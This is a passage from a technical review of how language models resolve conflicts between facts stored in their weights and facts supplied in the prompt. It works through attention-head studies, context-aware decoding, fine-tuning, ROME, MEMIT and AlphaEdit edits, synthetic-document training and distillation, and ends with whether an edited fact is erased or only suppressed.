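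Li and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simplified two-layer transformer, where a single head learns both to copy from the prompt and to recall a fact. The model gives the remembered answer when

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied token and the remembered answer. When the first layer's head is removed, the second layer's head can no longer copy and recalls the fact instead. An intervention that removes both heads, because both supported copying, therefore also removes the memory it was meant to strengthen.

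Their remedy, JuICE, uses only heads that help in every kind of conflict tested, and runs the model twice. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. On six kinds of fact, JuICE raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent when the prompt contained a coherent false passage, while Jin and colleagues' method reached 42.4 per cent. Changing heads can therefore steer a model, but a head's effect on one kind of prompt poorly predicts its effect on another.

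*Memory vs. Context?* repeats the warning about single heads, citing Li and colleagues, but did not test heads itself. Instead, it converted the residual stream at every layer of its 31 models into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probabilities of the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which fits the earlier finding that late heads matter most.

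More recently, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewired or Gated?* that context heads do have a dependable effect when the type of prompt stays the same. They disabled the five strongest context heads in three small models and measured how often each model followed a short false sentence. The rate fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama, while disabling random late heads made almost no difference. They didn't test whether disabling these heads has the opposite effect with a coherent passage, so the result doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection.

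*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tracked information through the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect whether information about a chosen name is present in the model's internal activity. Stored knowledge and knowledge from the prompt moved between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads. Conflicting knowledge left traces across the layers, while knowledge the two sources agreed on built up and gained more influence over the answer.

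The findings of distinct sets of heads and of heads that change roles may be compatible, because the two studies measured different things. The probe followed where information travelled, whereas Li and colleagues measured how the final answer changed when a head was removed. A head could carry information from the same source every time and still have opposite effects on the answer, depending on how later layers respond to it.

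### Context-aware decoding

It is possible to steer the answer without finding any heads. In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the software computes the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the context, and favours tokens that the context has made more probable. In the notation used for the two probabilities earlier, an answer's score is proportional to

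P(answer | question, context)^(1+a) / P(answer | question)^a

The setting a controls the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the news item about Apple has moved the model most of the way towards Ternus, but Cook is still slightly ahead. With invented probabilities and a = 1, the calculation is:

| Answer | With context | Without context | Score | Final probability |
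|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Cook | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 | 0.14 |
| John Ternus | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 | 0.86 |

The last column shows each score divided by the sum of the two. The context made Ternus 4.5 times as probable and Cook less probable, and the formula amplifies that change. With a = 0.5, Ternus would still be more probable, at about 0.69. In practice, the software repeats the calculation for every token of the answer.

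Shi and colleagues tested the method on Longpre and colleagues' passages with substituted names, using a = 1. LLaMA-30B gave the substituted name 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 per cent with the method. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models, which had already been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on requests paired with good responses), improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent. On the original passages, where nothing was false, this model's accuracy fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent.

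Dividing by a very small number can also promote nonsensical tokens. If a stray token had a probability of 0.001 with the news item and one in ten million without it, its score would be 10, well above the score for Ternus. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure. Developers can prevent it by allowing only tokens that were reasonably probable with the context.

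### Training a model to rely on its context

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning made models follow their context more closely at first and then less closely, even though many requests come with a text to work from. The study tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B repeatedly during tuning, on questions whose context contradicted what the models had learned. On one instruction set, Llama 2's rate of following the context rose from about 30 to 60 per cent and then fell to around 35, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in all three models and with all three instruction sets.

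Their explanation is that many training examples include a context the model doesn't need. If an example supplies an article on Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for, the model can answer from memory. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples that require the context, so these change the weights most. Once it has learned them, the examples it can answer from memory have more influence and shift attention back towards the subject of the question.

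Several experiments support this account. Removing examples about countries and capitals did not stop the decline in answers to questions about capitals, so the decline was not simply due to the model memorising more of the tested facts. Keeping only examples that came with a context did not stop the decline either. But it nearly disappeared when Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of those examples that the model could most easily answer without the context.

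They also tried adding passages with substituted names, the remedy that had worked for Longpre and colleagues. When the added passages amounted to 10 per cent of the original instruction data, Llama 2 followed false biographies more often, but it was no better at following instructions to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word. Its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test with true passages, fell from 76 to 62 per cent. Training on the added passages had taught it to avoid answers that matched its memory, and those answers are usually right on SQuAD.

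Later work also found that the composition of the training data matters. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* traces a similar loss to training examples in which the response hardly depends on what the user wrote. Marking the examples whose responses do depend on it helped models keep using their context. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models trained on examples with a context relied more on the context they were given, but also stored and used less knowledge of their own.

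Comparisons of models before and after tuning are less consistent. Pandere and colleagues' three base models followed a short false sentence 65 to 87 per cent of the time, while the instruction-tuned versions did so only 22 to 37 per cent of the time. The tuned versions still followed a coherent false passage 88 to 99 per cent of the time. The attention heads that mattered were largely the same in both versions, so tuning seems to have changed their strength more than their roles. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also found that tuned models tended to follow false statements less, across 18 models and 19 ways of phrasing a claim.

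*Memory vs. Context?* found that training after the base stage can either lower or raise a model's reliance on memory. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it lowered reliance by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. These comparisons cover only the start and end of tuning, so they can't show whether reliance on the context rose and fell in between. They do suggest that knowing a model is instruction-tuned helps little in predicting how it will treat a correction.

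### The cost of relying more on context

None of these methods checks whether the context is true. If the news item had wrongly named someone other than John Ternus, and the probabilities were the same, context-aware decoding would have given the wrong name a probability of 0.86. In the test with substituted names, every answer that counted as a success was a wrong name that the experimenters had put into a passage.

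Training can also make a model follow its prompt when the prompt is wrong. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained very small models, with up to 7.5 million parameters, on artificial tasks with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, models trained with more examples came to depend on them and followed them at test time even when they used a wrong rule. The effect was absent on one task and slight on another. It appeared where copying the pattern in the prompt was easier to learn than the rule.

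Steering a model towards its memory has the opposite drawback, because it also blocks true corrections. *Parameters vs. Context* proposes a method that looks for signs of conflict in the model's token probabilities and lets a developer adjust how far the model relies on each source. The developer still has to decide which source to trust more, which depends on the task. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, criticises earlier work for assuming that a model should always rely on the passage in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata reports that on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

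## How is a correction written into the weights?

For a model to answer "John Ternus" without the correction in its prompt, a developer has to change its weights. The simplest way is to train the model on statements of the fact. A developer can also calculate a change to a few weight matrices, train the model on thousands of generated documents, or train it to answer as it would with the correction in its prompt.

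### Fine-tuning on statements of the fact

One training example might pair the prompt "Apple's chief executive is" with the completion "John Ternus". Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for this example is

loss = −log P(John | prompt) − log P(Ternus | prompt, John)

Each term is large if the model gave that token a low probability. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts this way. They computed the loss only on the completion, so the models learned to produce the answer, not the prompt.

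Suppose the model gives Cook a probability of 0.90 and Ternus 0.10, as in the decoding example, and treat each name as a single token. The loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The gradient for each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the right token, which gives −0.90 for Ternus and +0.90 for Cook. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1, taken directly on the scores, would raise Ternus's score by 0.90 and lower Cook's by the same amount. The probabilities would then be 0.60 for Cook and 0.40 for Ternus. A second step would give 0.31 and 0.69, and a third 0.19 and 0.81.

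The loss has no term for Tim Cook, but his probability still falls because each step lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to its current probability, and his name has nearly all of the probability. The step changes these scores by changing weights, which also produce the scores for every other prompt. A step that makes "John Ternus" more probable after "Apple's chief executive is" can therefore make it more probable after "Microsoft's chief executive is".

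Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas LoRA updates only the two thin matrices B and A. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 16 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-4B, then permanently added BA to W. For full fine-tuning, they took steps about a seventh as large so that both methods would learn a first fact about equally well.

The choice of examples affected the result more than the choice between LoRA and full training. O'Neill and colleagues compared training on a fact repeated in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples. The varied examples reworded the fact, asked about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with the common knowledge it contradicted. One invented fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C, and one test question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid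 nitrogen. A strict grader required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact.

After training on one repeated statement, the models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, so they could often recite a fact that they failed to use. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Repeating the statement for longer did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact. For Apple, a developer would do better to write two dozen different examples, including some about who signs the annual report or who used to run the company, than to repeat one sentence.

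### Calculating the change to a matrix

Locate-and-edit methods calculate a change to the weights instead of reaching it through many training steps. They rely on the two matrices in the feed-forward part of a layer. The first helps turn the incoming vector into a list of activations, k, called a key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If the key represents Apple, the value can carry associations such as Tim Cook.

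Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements with noise added to the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had a large effect at the last token of the name. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the weight matrix W in one of these layers.

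The new matrix must return a chosen value v* for Apple's key. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

W' = W + (v* − Wk)k^T / (k^T k)

Here v* − Wk is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. Multiplying W' by k cancels the fraction and leaves Wk + (v* − Wk), which equals v*.

As a small example, suppose each key has two entries and each value has three, with the value's entries supporting Tim Cook, John Ternus and Satya Nadella in that order. Apple's key is (2, 1), Microsoft's is (1, 2), and the rows of W are (2, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). W then returns (3, 0, 0) for Apple and (0, 0, 3) for Microsoft. To change Apple's answer to John Ternus, we set v* to (0, 3, 0). The gap between v* and the current output is (−3, 3, 0) and k^T k is 5, so the change to W has the rows (−1.2, −0.6), (1.2, 0.6) and (0, 0).

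| Matrix | Value for Apple | Value for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| After the smallest change | (0, 3, 0) | (−2.4, 2.4, 3) |
| After ROME's weighted change | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

The smallest weight change that corrects the output for Apple also changes the output for Microsoft, because the two keys overlap. If these values were the final scores, the model's probability for Ternus as Microsoft's chief executive would rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

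### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME reduces this interference by taking account of the keys already in use. It replaces k^T in the formula with u^T:

W' = W + (v* − Wk)u^T / (u^T k), where u = C^(−1)k

C is the sum of kk^T over the stored keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. In the small example, u is (2/3, −1/3). Multiplying it by Microsoft's key gives zero, so Microsoft's value does not change. A real matrix handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so the weighting can reduce interference but cannot remove it. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the unweighted formula as ROME's, but the original method includes C.

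To use the formula, a developer needs k and v*. ROME obtains k by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. To find v*, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output vector by gradient descent until "Apple's chief executive is" continues with "John Ternus". The model computes the key at the word "Apple", before it has processed "chief executive", so the new value must change one relation without changing the company's other properties. The optimisation therefore also penalises changes to how the model continues "Apple is a".

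A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a fact and its reverse are stored separately, so correcting the answer to "Which company does John Ternus run?" takes a separate edit.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts, coincidentally using "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" as an example of what models can recall. Their method, MEMIT, puts all the new keys into a matrix K and all the gaps into a matrix R, and computes

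change = RK^T (C0 + KK^T)^(−1)

C0 is the average of kk^T over a sample of old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts against new ones, typically 15,000. Where ROME forces one new fact to fit exactly, MEMIT accepts small errors on all of them. (Suresh and Hariharan describe MEMIT as having no term that protects existing knowledge, but C0 is that term.)

MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers. In GPT-J, it finds the vector at layer 8 that would make the model output "John Ternus". It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that one, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It recomputes the keys after changing each layer, since a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

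Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argued that weighing old facts against new ones still damages the old ones when edits accumulate. AlphaEdit instead confines the change to directions that leave the stored keys unaffected. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K0 and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. It then builds a projection matrix P from those directions and applies the change only through P. Because PK0 is close to zero,

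(W + change × P)K0 ≈ WK0

and the protected keys return nearly the same values as before. An extra term discourages each new edit from disturbing earlier ones.

In the small example, protecting Microsoft's key (1, 2) leaves one usable direction, (2, −1), and the result is the same as ROME's. If AlphaEdit also protected Apple's key, no direction would remain and it could not write in Ternus. Real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of K0K0^T below 0.01 as zero. Suresh and Hariharan note that the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and in their tests the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

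### Training on synthetic documents

An edit requires a fact written as a subject, relation and object, which is awkward for anything more complicated. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to insert whole stories with AlphaEdit by splitting them into single-sentence claims. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lost its connection to the rest of the story. In a longer claim, the extra words became mixed into the key, because the activations at the end of a subject also reflect the text before it.

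Synthetic document fine-tuning avoids this problem by presenting the fact in ordinary text. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues' procedure had five steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact holds. For Apple, it would cover the April announcement, the handover on 1 September, Cook's move to executive chairman and Ternus's seat on the board.
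2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for documents of each type, and then write the documents.
3. Have a model criticise each draft and revise it.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the model to predict the next token throughout these texts, as in its original training.

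Most experiments inserted one fact into Llama 3.3 70B by training it with rank-64 LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web texts. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens per fact, and cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5.

The web pages and the tag both reduce the model's tendency to bring up the new fact in answers to distantly related questions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the tag works as a cue, letting the model learn that tagged documents are about the fact without learning to raise the subject everywhere.

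They also tested which parts of the procedure mattered. Revising the documents helped when it made them state the fact more directly and agree with the universe context, but making them more realistic did little. A second round of revision brought no further gain. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Using more varied prompts to generate the documents hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same with 24 examples.

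A developer may not need all 40,000 documents. The model usually began to adopt the new fact with 2,000 to 10,000, although the least plausible facts benefited from more. A very small LoRA addition, of rank 1, also recovered strong performance when training was extended to ten passes through the documents.

Slocum and colleagues could not train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they used generated conversations in which the assistant stated the fact. In a separate comparison, conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's messages, but less well when it covered only the assistant's.

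### Learning from a model that has the correction

Context distillation uses two copies of a model. The teacher receives a practice question with the correction in its prompt, and the student receives only the question. Training then changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference at each token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

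KL(teacher, student) = sum over tokens of P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

Suppose a news item about the handover leads the teacher to give Ternus a probability of 0.95 and Cook 0.05, while the student still gives Ternus 0.10 and Cook 0.90. The divergence is about 1.99. A step of size 1 on the student's scores would raise Ternus's score by 0.85 and lower Cook's by 0.85, because the teacher's and student's probabilities differ by that amount. Distillation moves the student's probability for Ternus towards the teacher's 0.95, whereas fine-tuning on the new answer pushes it towards 1.

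The method therefore depends on the teacher following the correction. In the decoding example, Cook was still slightly ahead after the news item, with a probability of 0.55, so a student that learned perfectly from that teacher would also prefer the old answer.

Either the teacher or the student can write the practice answers, and the choice affects what the student learns. For example, the student might begin an answer with "Apple's chief executive is Tim". A teacher given the news would seldom begin this way, so its answers rarely show how to continue from there. If the student writes the answers, the teacher can supply its probabilities at every position, including the one where the student wrote "Tim". Using student-written answers is known as on-policy distillation, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that the teacher can correct the student's own mistakes.

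*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation on teacher-written and student-written answers, using mathematics, text-based games and system prompts. Llama-3.2-3B answered 59.4 per cent of questions correctly without a medical system prompt and 66.4 per cent with one. After distillation, it scored 71.0 per cent without the prompt when trained on teacher-written answers and 76.3 per cent when trained on student-written ones. In mathematics, the advantage of student-written answers was only about a point. None of these tasks involved replacing a fact the model already held.

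Ye and colleagues also reversed the roles in the KL formula, so that the student's probabilities weight the sum. This makes the student concentrate on answers to which the teacher gives high probability, but the student could be slow to learn an unfamiliar name. If the student gave Ternus a probability of 0.001, a step of size 1 would raise his score by about 0.01, compared with 0.95 under the original formula. O'Neill and colleagues did distil invented facts, and tried both formulas on answers generated by the student. One student trained with the reversed formula on repeated statements collapsed into repetitive text.

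The same text may later appear in a distilled model's prompt, for instance when a search returns the news item again. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this with contexts such as system prompts and task hints. In 8 of 14 configurations, putting the context back lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that had been right without it.

### Data, computing and access

The four procedures differ most in how much text they need and how much control over the model they require.

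| Procedure | Data for one fact | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From one repeated statement to a few dozen varied examples | A short training run, cheaper in memory with LoRA | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model |
| Locate-and-edit | The fact as a triple, plus a reusable sample of text for the key statistics | A small optimisation for each fact and one matrix calculation per edited layer | Internal activity and individual weight matrices |
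| Synthetic documents | Thousands of generated documents and as many web pages | Generating and training on millions of tokens | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts generated conversations |
| Context distillation | The correction and practice questions, but no prepared answers | Running the teacher as well as the student, and generating new answers throughout if the student writes them | The teacher's token probabilities and the student's weights |

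A company that uses a closed model through a fine-tuning service can train it on examples or conversations, but cannot apply ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. These methods also need adapting to each model's layout, because they have to find the right matrix and the last token of the subject's name.

### What counts as success

Most tests of knowledge editing use three measures. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) still uses them. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, such as "Apple's chief executive is". Generalisation is success on paraphrases, such as "Who runs Apple?". Specificity, or neighbourhood success, is the share of related facts outside the edit that the model still gets right.

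Meng and colleagues' ROME paper introduced CounterFact partly to make the third measure harder. They edited GPT-2 XL with one false fact at a time, over 7,500 test cases, and obtained these percentages:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
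| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Both versions of fine-tuning taught the model the new statement almost perfectly. The version without a limit also spread the new answer to neighbours, while the limited version often failed on paraphrases. These baselines were trained on a single statement, so we can conclude little from them about fine-tuning on varied examples.

ROME lost its advantage when many facts had to be inserted. Meng and colleagues report that, after 10,000 real facts were edited in GPT-J, MEMIT answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions correctly, compared with 69.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 21.0 per cent for ROME applied one fact at a time. With 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on edited prompts and 94.2 per cent on paraphrases, and Suresh and Hariharan reproduced both figures to within a percentage point. AlphaEdit's score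 on neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, so protecting a sample of keys did not protect all the facts around an edit.

A high efficacy score also doesn't guarantee that the model is likely to give the new answer. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if both are improbable. A model that gave Ternus a probability of 0.02 and Cook 0.01 would pass, though it would seldom name either of them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME raised the new answer's average probability to 0.87 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 3.2 3B the average was only about 0.0002, yet the new answer was more probable than the old one in virtually every case.

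CounterFact's neighbours are subjects that share the old answer. For example, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the test checks that the model still gives physics as the field of other physicists. No other company has Tim Cook as its chief executive, so a test of the Apple correction would have to use different neighbours, such as the heads of other technology companies. The question-answering set zsRE uses unrelated facts, but the ROME paper found this a poor measure of damage because errors are more likely to spread to similar subjects.

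Researchers usually take all three measurements from the model's answers immediately after the edit, so the scores don't show whether the old fact is still recoverable from the weights or whether the correction will survive later fine-tuning. Holmov and colleagues found that old facts remained recoverable after ROME and MEMIT edits, and Cheng and colleagues found that later fine-tuning often undoes corrections.

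## Is the old fact erased or only suppressed?

After a successful correction, a model asked who runs Apple gives "Tim Cook" a low probability. Suppose the model initially gives Cook a probability of 0.90 and Ternus 0.10, and an edit adds 6 to Ternus's score without changing Cook's. Softmax turns the new scores into probabilities of about 0.98 for Ternus and 0.02 for Cook. The old fact is only suppressed, because everything that made the model answer "Tim Cook" is still in place, and anything that cancels the extra 6 brings that answer back. If the fact were erased, the weights would no longer support the old answer, and no method could recover it.

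The model answers the edited question the same way whether the old fact was erased or only suppressed, so researchers need other tests. They reword the question, ask about a consequence of the fact (such as who will sign Apple's next annual report), or tell the model that its answer is wrong. They also examine its internal activity with probes and try to recover the old answer. Only a successful recovery shows directly that the old fact is still there. The other tests mainly measure how firmly the new fact is established.

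### Old answers to reworded questions

In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model returned to an old answer when they reworded the question. With every method they tested, the model gave the new answer to the original wording 97 or 98 per cent of the time. But on paraphrased CounterFact questions, Qwen3-4B still gave the old answer 9.81 per cent of the time after LoRA training and 8.58 per cent after MEMIT. On zsRE, the rates were 6.80 and 8.32 per cent.

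The corrections carried over even less well than these rates suggest. On the same CounterFact paraphrases, the model gave the new answer only 25.29 per cent of the time after LoRA and 26.95 per cent after MEMIT. By subtraction, nearly two-thirds of its answers were neither the old one nor the new one, so an old answer can disappear from a model's output without the correction having worked.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CoRSA, reduced outdated answers on CounterFact to 1.28 per cent and raised correct ones to 39.71 per cent. It is a form of LoRA training with an extra term that widens the margin between the two answers:

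margin = log P(new answer | question) − log P(old answer | question)

In the Apple example, the edit raises this margin from −2.2 to 3.8 without changing Cook's score, so a wide margin doesn't show that the old fact is gone from the weights. Nguyen and colleagues call this part of the method "conflicting knowledge suppression", and they found that some old answers that had seemed gone returned after later training on other facts.

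### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues studied what they call belief depth, or how closely an inserted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. Here, a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. They measured whether the fact affects related answers (generality), whether it survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model's internal activity for it resembles that for true statements.

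They used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility, mostly inserting one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B:

- Events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Nothing in the training data contradicts these.
- Recent events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
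- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The Apple correction falls between the first two grades. The handover happened after many models' cutoffs, but their weights do hold a competing answer.

For each fact, the team compared a system prompt, edits made with AlphaEdit, and training on synthetic documents. To give prompting a good chance of working, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best.

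The generality tests measured whether models applied a false fact in related tasks, without direct questions about it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also account for the higher temperature when asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries or when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the false facts in such tasks, though much less when the facts were egregious. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. An edit often changed only one part of a story, and making more edits for each claim did not consistently help.

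Prompted and document-trained models responded differently when challenged on a false fact. In one false story, Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022; they actually rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model then gave the true result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one, including its invented 52 to 48 per cent margin.

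The same difference appeared across most of the facts. Prompted beliefs weakened sharply under this instruction, and prompted models often gave them up during a four-turn debate with another model. Most document-trained beliefs survived both. In Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of extending the reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently weakened the document-trained beliefs either, and the model changed sides in at most 10 per cent of its written reasoning.

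Document training worked least well on egregiously false facts. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. At least in that case, the true law was still available after training. More generally, the probability that the original model gave the false option predicted the success of training fairly well, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

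Evidence in the prompt was much more effective than argument. When a search tool returned a detailed account of the true events, document-trained models often dropped the false version. But they got the true version from the search result rather than recovering the old fact. A false search result moved the original model about as far in the other direction, so the test mostly measured how readily models follow their context.

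### What probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to classify statements as true or false from activity in one of Llama's middle layers. After prompting or document training, these probes usually classified the inserted fact as true and the original as false, again with the exception of egregious facts.

The result for prompting is awkward for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a test of erasure. A system prompt changes no weights, so the original fact was certainly still stored when the probe classified it as false. The probe seems to detect what the model is treating as true at that moment, which can differ from what its weights hold. (The paper's introduction says that prompted facts look different internally from genuine knowledge, but that is true only of a stricter probe.)

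For the stricter test, the team inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts that needed no insertion. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the other one, so a probe could use any consistent difference between false insertions and true statements that carried over to a new subject. The probes caught most of the false facts, but they missed all the events inserted by training on documents that were from after the cutoff, and three of the five from before it.

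Only the three earlier events had an old version to replace, so the evidence that a correction can look just like genuine knowledge comes from only a few cases. If probes can detect a correction, that is also weak evidence that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up traces of this.

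### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested for suppression more directly, by trying to bring old answers back. Their tool was a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. If W' is the edited matrix and K the mask, the model computes with

W' ⊙ K

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

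They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact. Training favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other output close to the original. They then tested the mask on 1,700 other ROME edits. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once to train the mask and another 1,000 to test it. The table gives the results on the test edits, in per cent. "Old answer preferred" means the old answer was more probable than the new one, and "top prediction restored" means the most probable next token was the same as before the edit.

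| Method and model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred, no mask | Old answer preferred, with mask | Top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 | 60 |

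MEMIT changes several layers, but the share of weights removed is measured only against the layer with the mask. In GPT-2 XL, 4.5 per cent of that layer was 0.9 per cent of all the edited weights. The ROME masks also restored the preference for the old answer on kinds of fact absent from their training, in 77 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama.

The mask had to work for thousands of edits, so it could not store a separate answer for each. The old answers to unseen questions must therefore have come largely from the rest of the model, although the mask may also have pushed the model toward likely guesses, such as "French" as the mother tongue of someone with a French name.

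Holmov and colleagues explain the result by tracing what each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's feed-forward part normally added 0.13 to the score of the answer. After a ROME edit, it added 4.55 to the score of the new one, 35 times as much. Attention heads in later layers then drew heavily on this signal and raised the new answer's score further. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's own signal grew only modestly, but attention in layers 19 to 21 amplified it in the same way. The later feed-forward layers kept contributing to the old and new answers in broadly similar ways. On this account, excess attention to the edit outweighs the old fact, much as the extra 6 did in the Apple example. Applying the mask removed this excess attention.

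They also kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, to see whether editing could work without those weights. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that editing requires these weights, but this is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. They also report no comparison with a random mask of the same size, so part of the fall could come from disabling a tenth of the layer that ROME edits.

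The mask acts on the same matrix as the edit, so it might simply delete the edit. That would still show that the old fact had survived elsewhere, but we would learn little about how edits work. Only 18 per cent of the weights the mask removed were among those ROME had changed most, so the mask did more than remove the largest changes.

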